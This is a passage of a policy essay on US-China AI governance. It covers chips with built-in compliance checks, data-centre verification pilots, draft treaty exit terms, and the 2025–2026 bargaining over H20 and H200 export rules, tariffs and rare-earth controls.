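States could agree to use chips that block forbidden work, instead of monitoring how a rival uses its chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes an AI chip that shares a sealed enclosure with a second processor that checks the chip's work against agreed rules. The chip disables itself if someone opens the enclosure. The same design could count operations or require a licence that expires unless the parties renew it.

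Neither state would trust a processor that the other had designed alone. Aarne and Petrie suggest reviewing an existing design together or developing a new one jointly. If relations are too poor for that, each side could make its own processor to the same specification, and the chip would lock if the two processors' outputs differed. Or each side could build the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would want them to be hard to open. Using two of each component might raise the extra cost from about 5 per cent to 10 per cent.

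Inspectors would also test some of the finished devices. Testing one in every thousand would give them a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one faulty device if there were 1,000, more than 99 per cent if there were 5,000, and 0.1 per cent if there was only one. A state would need thousands of compromised chips to break a limit on large-scale computing, but Aarne and Petrie note that a single one may be enough to extract a model. The hardware would therefore be better at enforcing a compute limit than at guarding a sealed copy of the leader's weights.

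None of this will be ready soon. Ansari sorted 20 hardware measures by readiness and found that the ones a treaty most needs are the least developed. By one estimate, chips that reliably meter their own use would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become common. H100 chips already contain counters that could help, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, so a determined owner might interfere with them. Ansari argues that the hardware does not have to be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can detect tampering, as they can with the seals on nuclear material.

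Few states would accept computers that a rival could turn off with a remote switch. Requiring several governments to agree before anyone used the switch might help, but nobody has worked out such a system in detail.

### Checking what a data centre is doing

Because new chips will take a long time, engineers are also working on devices that fit around existing chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) concluded that states could verify compliance with rules for AI data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would combine simple, single-purpose checking devices with a data centre that both sides had verified and could use for confidential calculations.

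Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes how the check could work. The operator declares what its computers have done, while devices on the network cables record the data passing through. Each side then reruns the declared work on computers it trusts and compares the results with the record. The two sides cross-check their results under rules that protect the operator's secrets.

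*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a 2026 post by the engineering firm Amodo, describes two current projects. Amodo is building a pilot of this kind of check on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is running a test bed with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. Both companies are describing their own work, and success on a few racks would not prove that the method works in a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips.

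Some parts exist only as plans. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* specifies a device that would sit at the boundary of a group of AI computers, record the data going in and out, and remove hidden signals. It estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

These methods could ease the problem Coe and Vaynman identified, that inspectors learn too much. An inspector who walks through a data centre can remember anything of interest they see, but a program can be designed to report only whether the operator kept to the rule. Lawfare reports that the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated a privacy-preserving check in which all parties can inspect the code. Someone still has to install the devices, though, and a state may not want foreign equipment near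 its military computers.

The checks were at very different stages in late 2026.

| Check | What it can establish | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Site visits | Whether declared chips are present | Usable now |
| Location reporting | Whether a working chip is in a permitted area | Feasible soon |
| Network records and rerunning | What declared chips have done | Pilots on a few racks |
| Metering and licences inside the chip | How much work a chip has done, with the power to stop it | Needs years of research |
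| Joint approval of each training run | That no large run starts without both sides' consent | No prototype |

### Safety research that rivals could share

Since verification needs more research, rivals could begin by doing some of it together. Bucknall and colleagues judge verification methods and protocols to be the safest areas for joint work. They consider four risks of cooperation: it could advance dangerous AI everywhere, help the rival more than one's own side, reveal secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm. Only helping the rival more is a relative loss in itself, although revealing a secret can easily lead to one.

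Verification research can keep that risk low by limiting what each side observes. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, states allowed surveillance flights over their territory, but only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution. Sabotage is the greater danger. One side could hide a flaw in a jointly built device and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such devices in the open and paying outsiders who find flaws.

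Protocols could include a common definition of an AI incident, or standards for protecting model weights that do not reveal how any company protects its weights. The main risk is that a government will push for standards that favour its own industry.

A shared research computer would be more useful to both sides but could also serve other projects. However, Bucknall and colleagues think a large secret gain is less likely on a shared system, because each side can see how the other uses it.

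Testing is the most delicate area for cooperation, because techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities also improve its performance. Researchers found that telling language models to "think step by step" made them much better at many tasks, and some developers have built the instruction into their products. Rivals could more safely work together on tests for bias or false statements than on tests of a model's ability to attack computer networks.

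These rankings are expert judgements, and nobody has measured how much each kind of cooperation would narrow a lead. Still, the research a leader would need the least compensation to cooperate on would also make a larger bargain possible.

### Incentives, inspection and exit in the draft agreements

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would make the United States and China the first members of its governing council. The main incentive for both is to avoid a catastrophe. Other states that joined could receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. States that refused would lose access to AI chips and might face sanctions.

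The draft does not compensate the United States for losing its lead, which the paper lists as a drawback, so it would fail the test of leaving the gap unchanged. It could leave the United States no worse off only if the American government saw the danger as very serious. The lead may also be worth less than it seems, since Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

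The draft would at first give inspectors continuous physical access to chips, and each power would also use its own intelligence services to look for secret projects. The paper acknowledges that this could expose sensitive information. It proposes starting with confidence-building and openness, and adding the stricter terms as political support grows.

The restrictions would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. Possible conditions for lifting them include a long record of success in safety research and an expert consensus that its methods work. The parties could easily disagree about whether these conditions held, and a laggard might suspect the leader of using the disagreement to keep it behind.

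Finke looked for better exit terms in earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None of these treaties set out specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members could not agree on conditions within the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

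A member could also leave after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre took about that long to build, so members could respond if a country outside the agreement started to catch up. This clause is risky in a bargain between two rivals. A laggard could plan its new data centres before giving notice, and it would keep any know-how it had received. A leader that provided only hosted access could at least end the service the day notice arrived.

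The five-year term would also end before chips that meter their own use were widely available, since they would take between five and a half and eight years to develop and spread. A first agreement would therefore have to rely on site visits, location reports and devices outside the chips.

### Whether a laggard would accept a ceiling

A compute limit that compensates for sharing has to last only as long as the shared technology gives the laggard something it would not otherwise have had. A temporary limit is less open to the objection that no ambitious state will agree to stay behind for ever. Japan's rejection of the naval ratio supports that objection, since Japan had received a valuable concession in return for accepting it.

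In the opening example, sharing raises the leader's score from 100 to 104 and the laggard's from 70 to 82. Suppose that without a deal, the laggard's own research would raise its score by 3 points a year, and that with a deal, that research would only duplicate what the leader had already shared.

| Years after the deal | Gap without a deal | Gap with sharing and no limit | Points the limit must take from the laggard |
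|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 22 | 8 |
| 1 | 27 | 22 | 5 |
| 2 | 24 | 22 | 2 |
| 3 | 21 | 22 | 0 |

The leader can relax the limit each year and lift it after three years, and still never have a smaller lead than it would have had without a deal. The laggard also does better throughout than it would have alone. But if the shared know-how speeds up the laggard's later research, the limit has to last longer, and neither state can know in advance how much longer. Finke's idea of raising the limit in steps would let them adjust it as they learned more.

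The laggard would still have to believe that the leader would let the ceiling rise. If each increase needed the leader's consent, the leader could always find a reason to wait. If increases were automatic, a laggard that had cheated might get them anyway. The parties could make each increase automatic unless inspectors reported a breach. Both would then care who appointed the inspectors.

Justen raises a harder problem that the essay does not solve. Very advanced AI might one day allow the leading state to break almost any promise with few consequences. A laggard that expected this would put little value on a higher ceiling promised in three years, and would want chips or weights now, because the leader could not take them back.

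## What the United States and China have traded over AI since 2025

Since 2025 the United States and China have bargained over the chips that train and run AI models, and over the rare earths that American industry needs for magnets and electronics. Neither country has yet traded a frontier model to the other.

Selling chips differs from sharing a model in ways that affect compensation. A leader can keep using a model after giving its rival a copy, but American companies can't use a chip that has been sold to China. A chip's value also depends on what the buyer's engineers can do with it, whereas a model comes with its abilities built in. Chips become obsolete within a few years, so the seller's loss fades, except for any models and experience the buyer gained in the meantime. Chips have a market price, which makes a payment easier to agree on, but that price reflects what customers will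 pay and is a poor guide to how much the chips strengthen a rival.

### A share of H20 sales

Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers and made it just weak enough to meet the American export limits of 2023. In April 2025 the American government began to require a licence for it anyway, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for inventory it could no longer sell. The government changed its mind in July. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the American government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China. President Trump said he had first asked for 20 per cent.

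The arrangement had a weak legal basis, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the main export-control law forbids fees for licence applications. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a regulation to put the arrangement into effect.

Beijing also had doubts about the H20. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained hidden ways to track it or shut it down, citing proposals in Congress for such tracking. Nvidia denied that it did. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October, 15 per cent of which would be $7.5 million.

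The episode exposed a conflict between two forms of compensation. If a leader wants to track its chips, a rival that fears surveillance will find them less attractive and pay less for them.

### The January 2026 rule

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell a much better chip, the H200, to approved customers in China, and that the United States would receive 25 per cent. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports, set out most of the conditions in January. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusing such licences with case-by-case review.

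The rule measures a chip by its *total processing performance* (TPP), roughly the trillions of operations it can do each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800, nearly seven times the H20's. The ceiling of 21,000 admits the H200 and AMD's MI325X but excludes Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

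Together with a tariff that Trump imposed on 14 January, the rule combines a payment, a compute limit and something like a verification right.

| Part of the package | Main terms | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | 25 per cent tariff on the chips as they enter the United States | An American company may bear the cost |
| Limit on each chip | TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second | A buyer can use more chips |
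| Limit on volume | Exports to China of at most half of what American customers have received of the same product | Leaves out chips that Chinese firms rent abroad |
| Testing | An independent American laboratory checks each shipment before export | Ends when the chips leave |
| Customer checks | The buyer screens its users, and the exporter lists remote users in China and seven other places | The buyer does much of the checking |

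The BIS rule itself contains no payment term, but it requires chips bound for China to pass through the United States, where they incur the tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and the more lenient policy covers only exports from the United States, after testing there. Chips that stay in American data centres are exempt from the tariff. Taxing the chips as imports allowed the government to avoid an open export tax. Loveless, in *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*, calls the result a "25% U.S. Cut".

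The exporter must also certify that the sale will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from American customers. This is meant to keep exports from leaving American buyers short of chips, a loss that does not arise with models.

Other conditions bar military users from having the chips or accessing them remotely. A cloud company that rents out the chips needs BIS's agreement to pass the weights of models trained on them to anyone the licence does not name. It is hard to see how a Chinese developer that publishes its weights could meet that condition, or how BIS would detect a private transfer.

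### What the volume ceiling limits

The 50 per cent ceiling applies to each product separately and is based on all the units American customers have received since that product's launch. If American customers have received a million H200s, Chinese customers may receive up to 500,000. The ceiling keeps rising until American customers move from the H200 to newer chips.

The ceiling lets China buy half as many H200s as American customers have, but these may be equivalent to only a small fraction of American customers' total computing power. Suppose American customers have 1 million H200s and 3 million newer chips with twice the processing performance. Together these equal 7 million H200s, so the 500,000 sold to China would provide about 7 per cent as much computing power. The ceiling doesn't count chips that China makes, smuggles in or rents in other countries, so it does not cap the country's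 total computing power.

BIS said the conditions were meant to ensure that China's computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States. That aim is much weaker than keeping the gap unchanged, because it would still be met if the US lead shrank from 30 points to one.

### Who pays the 25 per cent

Suppose an H200 sells for $25,000 and the tariff applies to the full price. If Nvidia doesn't change its price, the Chinese buyer pays $25,000, of which $6,250 goes to the US Treasury and $18,750 to Nvidia. Without the tariff, Nvidia would keep the full $25,000. The United States as a whole receives the same amount in both cases, so the tariff only changes how Nvidia and the US government split the money.

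The charge weakens the laggard only if the seller passes it on to the buyer through a higher price. If the price rose to about $33,300, the buyer would bear the whole charge and Nvidia would still receive $25,000. Most buyers and sellers split such a charge, and a buyer who can get a domestic or smuggled chip instead will not accept much of an increase.

China mainly pays the purchase price, as in any export sale. The US government's share looks more like an internal side payment, in which the company that gains from the deal compensates the public for the risk. But that money goes to the general budget, and no law reserves it for defence or for AI research that might restore the US lead.

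Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* estimates that the rule would let China buy about 900,000 H200-equivalents. Introl sells data-centre services, so this is only a rough estimate of the scale. At $25,000 each, the chips would bring in $22.5 billion in sales and about $5.6 billion in tariffs. In November 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, so even sales of the full allowance would not have brought in a large sum for either the company or the government.

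The percentages did not follow from any published estimate of the harm to security. The government's share of the price rose from 15 per cent for the H20 to 25 per cent for the H200, which has almost seven times the processing performance. A more expensive chip brings in more money at the same percentage, but neither percentage seems to have been an attempt to price a loss of security.

### What Beijing accepted

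Beijing was less interested than American officials expected in a deal that seemed generous in Washington. China signalled that companies should buy the H200 only in "special circumstances" (investingLive, *US eases Nvidia H200 export rules to China under strict conditions*, 2026). David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said China was "rejecting" the chip and outmanoeuvring the American strategy (Roy, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, 2026).

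Reuters reported in late January that Beijing had allowed three large technology companies to buy several hundred thousand H200s. A month later, Nvidia said that Washington had licensed small amounts, but that the company had not yet earned any revenue from them and did not know whether China would let the chips in.

Nvidia then ended the sales. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors on 17 November 2026 that the company would no longer ship licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. The wording implies that Nvidia had already shipped some. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-centre computing in China in its $130 billion forecast for the following quarter.

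Chinese AI companies wanted Nvidia's chips, but their government wanted to build an industry that could do without them. Each company that bought Nvidia's chips was one fewer customer for Huawei and other domestic makers. Bargaining models usually assume that a laggard wants as much of the leader's technology as it can afford, but a rival with the Chinese government's aim may ask for something in return for buying it.

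### Whether revenue can repay a loss of security

The decision to sell the H200 met resistance in Congress from the start. Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift* reports that prosecutors unsealed a smuggling case involving $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips the day Trump announced that H200 sales would become legal. In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would let Congress block exports of advanced chips, much as it can block arms sales.

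The main objection is that money and security are not interchangeable. Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said in December that a government has only one pre-eminent function, national security, and that profit must never come before it. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she had never met an American of either party who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI technology. Both statements are in Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*.

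Taken literally, Scott's position leaves no bargaining range, because no payment could make up for any loss of security. In practice, governments accept some risk when they sell aircraft, machine tools and university places to rivals. A more careful objection is that the tariff revenue would buy little security. If the tariff brought in $5.6 billion, the United States could not use it to get the chips back, and it was not short of money for AI.

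Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, defended the sales on different grounds, arguing that export controls should change with technology and that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen the American "technology ecosystem". The reasoning is that Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips also use its software, and that the money they spend on Nvidia does not help Huawei catch up. On this view, the United States is compensated for selling chips today by China's continued dependence and the slower growth of its chip industry.

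The disagreement therefore depends on whether American chips replace Chinese ones or add to them. Introl's estimate of 900,000 was twice what China could make in 2026, or about 450,000. If China bought that many and kept making its own, its new supply would triple. If the purchases completely replaced domestic production, its supply would double and its chipmakers would lose a year of sales. So even in the government's best case, the United States would accept a smaller lead now to get a larger one later.

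Beijing's response supports part of the US government's reasoning, because China would have had no need to hold its companies back if it saw no danger in depending on American chips. But the response also weakens the case for the policy. If China lets companies buy American chips only where domestic ones are inadequate, it fills its worst shortages without becoming dependent, and its own chipmakers keep the rest of the market.

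### Remote access and the November rule

The January ceiling applied to chips sent to China, but Chinese companies can also use chips in other countries remotely. Scott told the Senate of reports that Chinese developers were doing this with advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. American rules already restricted sales to Chinese companies' own data centres abroad, as BIS (2026) restated in guidance issued on 31 May, but Chinese companies could still rent computing power from non-Chinese companies.

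BIS moved to close it with an interim rule filed on 16 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter anywhere now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is a combined TPP of 12 million, and facilities that work as a single network count as one.

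That is equivalent to about 760 H200s. At half their full speed, these chips would need about a month for a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. The threshold is therefore low enough to interfere with large training runs, but a foreign data centre could still provide a Chinese customer with a useful amount of computing power.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned companies. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had determined that these countries carry a higher than normal risk of diversion. Their governments were not party to any bargain between Washington and Beijing, but their data-centre industries will bear part of the burden of enforcing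 American limits.

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The threat of restrictions is one way to influence how operators use chips that the United States can no longer recall. An operator in Malaysia owns its chips, but it will want the next generation, which Washington can threaten to withhold. This works only on buyers who expect to need more American chips, which is another reason Beijing might prefer Chinese ones.

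The same rule abolishes the separate export-control category for AI model weights that the Biden administration created in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced. Washington has tightened its control over the machines that run AI models but given up a licensing category for the models themselves. A government would need some way to control models if it planned to trade access to them.

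Officials disagreed about how strict to be. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) describes divisions in the administration over foreign chip sales, especially Nvidia's. BIS (2026), unusually, stated in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. A rival that negotiates with one American department therefore has to take the others into account.

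### Smuggling and the Senate hearing

For years Nvidia denied that its most advanced chips were reaching China illegally. On 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time Huang had publicly acknowledged smuggling.

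Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that American officials are investigating on suspicion of diverting chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang learned of the investigation in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. According to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026), Huang said Nvidia's own inspections of Megaspeed's data centres had raised concerns because Megaspeed seemed reluctant to let Nvidia examine some of the equipment.

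The inspections seem to have partly worked, because this reluctance alerted Nvidia. But Nvidia could only end future sales. It could not take back the chips the customer already had, or even force the customer to show them. Nvidia also had a financial interest in finding nothing wrong. Johnson cites reports that Nvidia's deals with Megaspeed were worth $12 billion.

The January rule deals with that conflict of interest only for the tests that verify the chips before export. The laboratory must have no stake in the buyer, the exporter or anyone else in the sale. After the chips arrive, the rule depends heavily on the Chinese buyer's account of who uses them. BIS reserves the right to check this account by any method it considers appropriate, but American officials cannot inspect a data centre in China without Chinese cooperation.

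Huang told senators that Nvidia had developed a system called Fleet Intelligence to help locate its chips. As the H20 episode showed, Chinese buyers may avoid chips with such a system. Chips that nobody can locate are worth more to smugglers.

Smuggling also limits the price of legal chips. If Nvidia keeps $25,000 for an H200 and the buyer pays the whole tariff, the legal price is about $33,300. A smuggler who can deliver one for $30,000 will undercut that price and will not ask for a list of users. Payments and conditions on legal sales therefore require strict enforcement against smuggling. But every chip that China can obtain illegally improves its position without a deal, so the United States loses less by selling than the number of legal exports would suggest.

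Warren also asked why the government had let Huang put profit ahead of security, and senators of both parties called for Nvidia's directors to testify. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the committee authorised a subpoena for Secretary Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. House Democrats have separately asked for records of the Megaspeed investigation (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026). This scrutiny makes it politically harder to reopen chip sales, whatever China offers in return.

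### Rare earths for export controls

The two governments had more success with linkage when they traded one restriction for another. China processes most of the world's rare earths, which go into magnets for motors, missiles and hard drives. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. American carmakers soon ran short.

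A first truce in Geneva in May did not restore the supply of rare earths. The United States accused China of delaying export licences, and restricted its own exports to China of chip-design software, ethane and jet-engine parts. In June, negotiators in London agreed that China would approve rare-earth exports and the United States would lift the new restrictions.

In autumn 2025 the two countries repeated this sequence on a larger scale. On 29 September the United States extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed firms, under what is known as the affiliates rule. Ten days later China announced much wider rare-earth controls, including a separate review of exports for making advanced chips and for AI research with possible military uses. Trump then threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, they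 agreed to suspend the new measures for a year. According to the Federal Register (2025), the United States suspended the affiliates rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026, and China suspended its October controls until 10 November 2026.

The United States also cut a tariff it had imposed over fentanyl from 20 to 10 per cent. The White House said that in return for this and other concessions, China would buy 12 million tonnes of soybeans by the end of 2025 and 25 million tonnes in each of the next three years.

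The exchange of controls is the clearest case of issue linkage in this record, and it worked because each side held something the other could not quickly replace. But the two governments mostly lifted restrictions they had recently imposed. Suppose the leader and the laggard in the opening example start at 100 and 70, and each imposes a restriction that sets the other back by 5. They fall to 95 and 65. If they lift both restrictions, each gains 5, and the gap stays at 30 throughout. Such a trade easily passes the strict test of compensation, but only because it returns both states to where they began.

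Issue linkage also gives each state a reason to create restrictions it can later trade away. Without the affiliates rule, the United States would have had one fewer concession to offer in Busan, and China could draw the same conclusion about its October controls. China also kept its April licensing system, so it could still slow rare-earth deliveries without openly breaking the truce. Almost a year later, the White House was still discussing how to return rare-earth shipments to "appropriate levels".

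### Deals at the same meeting

American officials have sometimes claimed more linkage than there was. In July 2025 Lutnick said that the government had put H20 sales "in the trade deal with the magnets", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the chips as part of a wider set of exchanges. These accounts imply that Washington traded AI chips for minerals, but China's commerce ministry said that the Americans had approved the sales on their own initiative, and no published text links the chips to the minerals. Beijing then discouraged companies from buying the chips, which would have been unlikely if it had just made concessions to get them.

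Summits make this harder to judge because leaders announce many agreements at once. Trump and Xi met in Beijing earlier in 2026 and again in Washington in September. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) lists the results of the Washington meeting. The two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents, hold a first dialogue on AI in November, and improve communication between their militaries. They would keep working on an existing pledge to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of goods, most of them non-sensitive items such as farm products and holiday decorations. China would buy at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028. A joint Board of Trade had begun work that week.

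Neither government described the AI channel as conditional on coal or tariffs. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs but analysts valued the working groups it created. The channel probably needed no side payment, because it belongs with the written protocols that Bucknall and colleagues consider easier for rivals to share.

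One measure is more likely to have been a condition for another, rather than to have coincided with it by chance, if the two start and end together, if both governments describe them as an exchange, or if one lapses when the other fails.

| Issues | Evidence | Were they conditional? |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates rule and China's October 2025 controls | Both sides suspended them for the same year | Yes |
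| H20 sales and rare-earth magnets | American officials described a trade, and Beijing did not | Disputed |
| H200 sales and the truce | Trump announced the sales, and the rule mentions no Chinese commitment | No sign of it |
| AI incident channel, coal and tariff cuts | The leaders announced them after one summit | No sign of it |

The timing of the November rule also suggests that chips were outside the truce. BIS issued it in the week Trump was due to travel to China to meet Xi at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. If access to American chips had been a condition of the truce, the rule would have broken it. But the Hindustan Times reports that American officials prepared for a Chinese response, so they at least expected Beijing to connect the rule to the truce.

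Package deals between the two may still be possible. Some links may remain secret, as Nixon's bargain with Japan over Okinawa and textiles did. But a secret condition gives weak protection to the leading country when it shares AI, because that country cannot easily tell its legislature or allies what the rival has promised.

### China as a seller

China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology that is already public would be exempt.

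The draft thus treats hosted access as safe and the transfer of a working model as something for the state to control, much as Western proposals do. It also makes it harder to describe the United States simply as the leader and China as the laggard. If each country is ahead in some techniques, they could trade those techniques, which would change the gap between them less than a one-way transfer and would not require them to set a price.

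The ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Beijing could also offer to relax the controls in a later negotiation, as it did with its rare-earth controls. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect, so the government will learn who is selling what before it decides how strict to be.

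The exemption for public technology limits the draft's value in a bargain. Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so Washington would offer little in return for a licence to import models that anyone can download.

### How long the terms lasted

The truce of May 2025 was for 90 days, and an extension in August added another 90. The Busan agreement was for a year, and in Washington the leaders extended it by two months, to January 2027. As Fearon's argument would predict, negotiators have less reason to hold out over terms that will soon expire. Short terms also let each side stop quickly if the other cheats. But every renewal is another chance to demand more, and a two-month extension is too short for companies to rely on when deciding whether to build a factory or a data centre.

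Policy on chips changed even more often. Between April 2025 and November 2026, the United States stopped H20 sales, allowed them for a fee, allowed H200 sales under conditions and for a larger fee, and then tightened its controls on chips outside China. Nvidia gave up on the licensed H200 ten months after the January 2026 rule took effect. The Washington naval treaty, by comparison, lasted more than 13 years.

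This instability weakened the government's case for selling chips. If the United States wanted China to depend on American chips, it had to persuade Chinese buyers that the supply would continue, and by November 2026 they had good reason to expect that it would not. A laggard considering whether to replace its own AI programme with hosted access to an American model would look at the same record.

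Much also depends on decisions made outside the negotiations. Lutnick is due before the Senate on 17 December. The truce expires in January, and public comments on the November rule close the same month. Foreign data centres with large Chinese customers are due to learn by mid-February whether they will get their licences.
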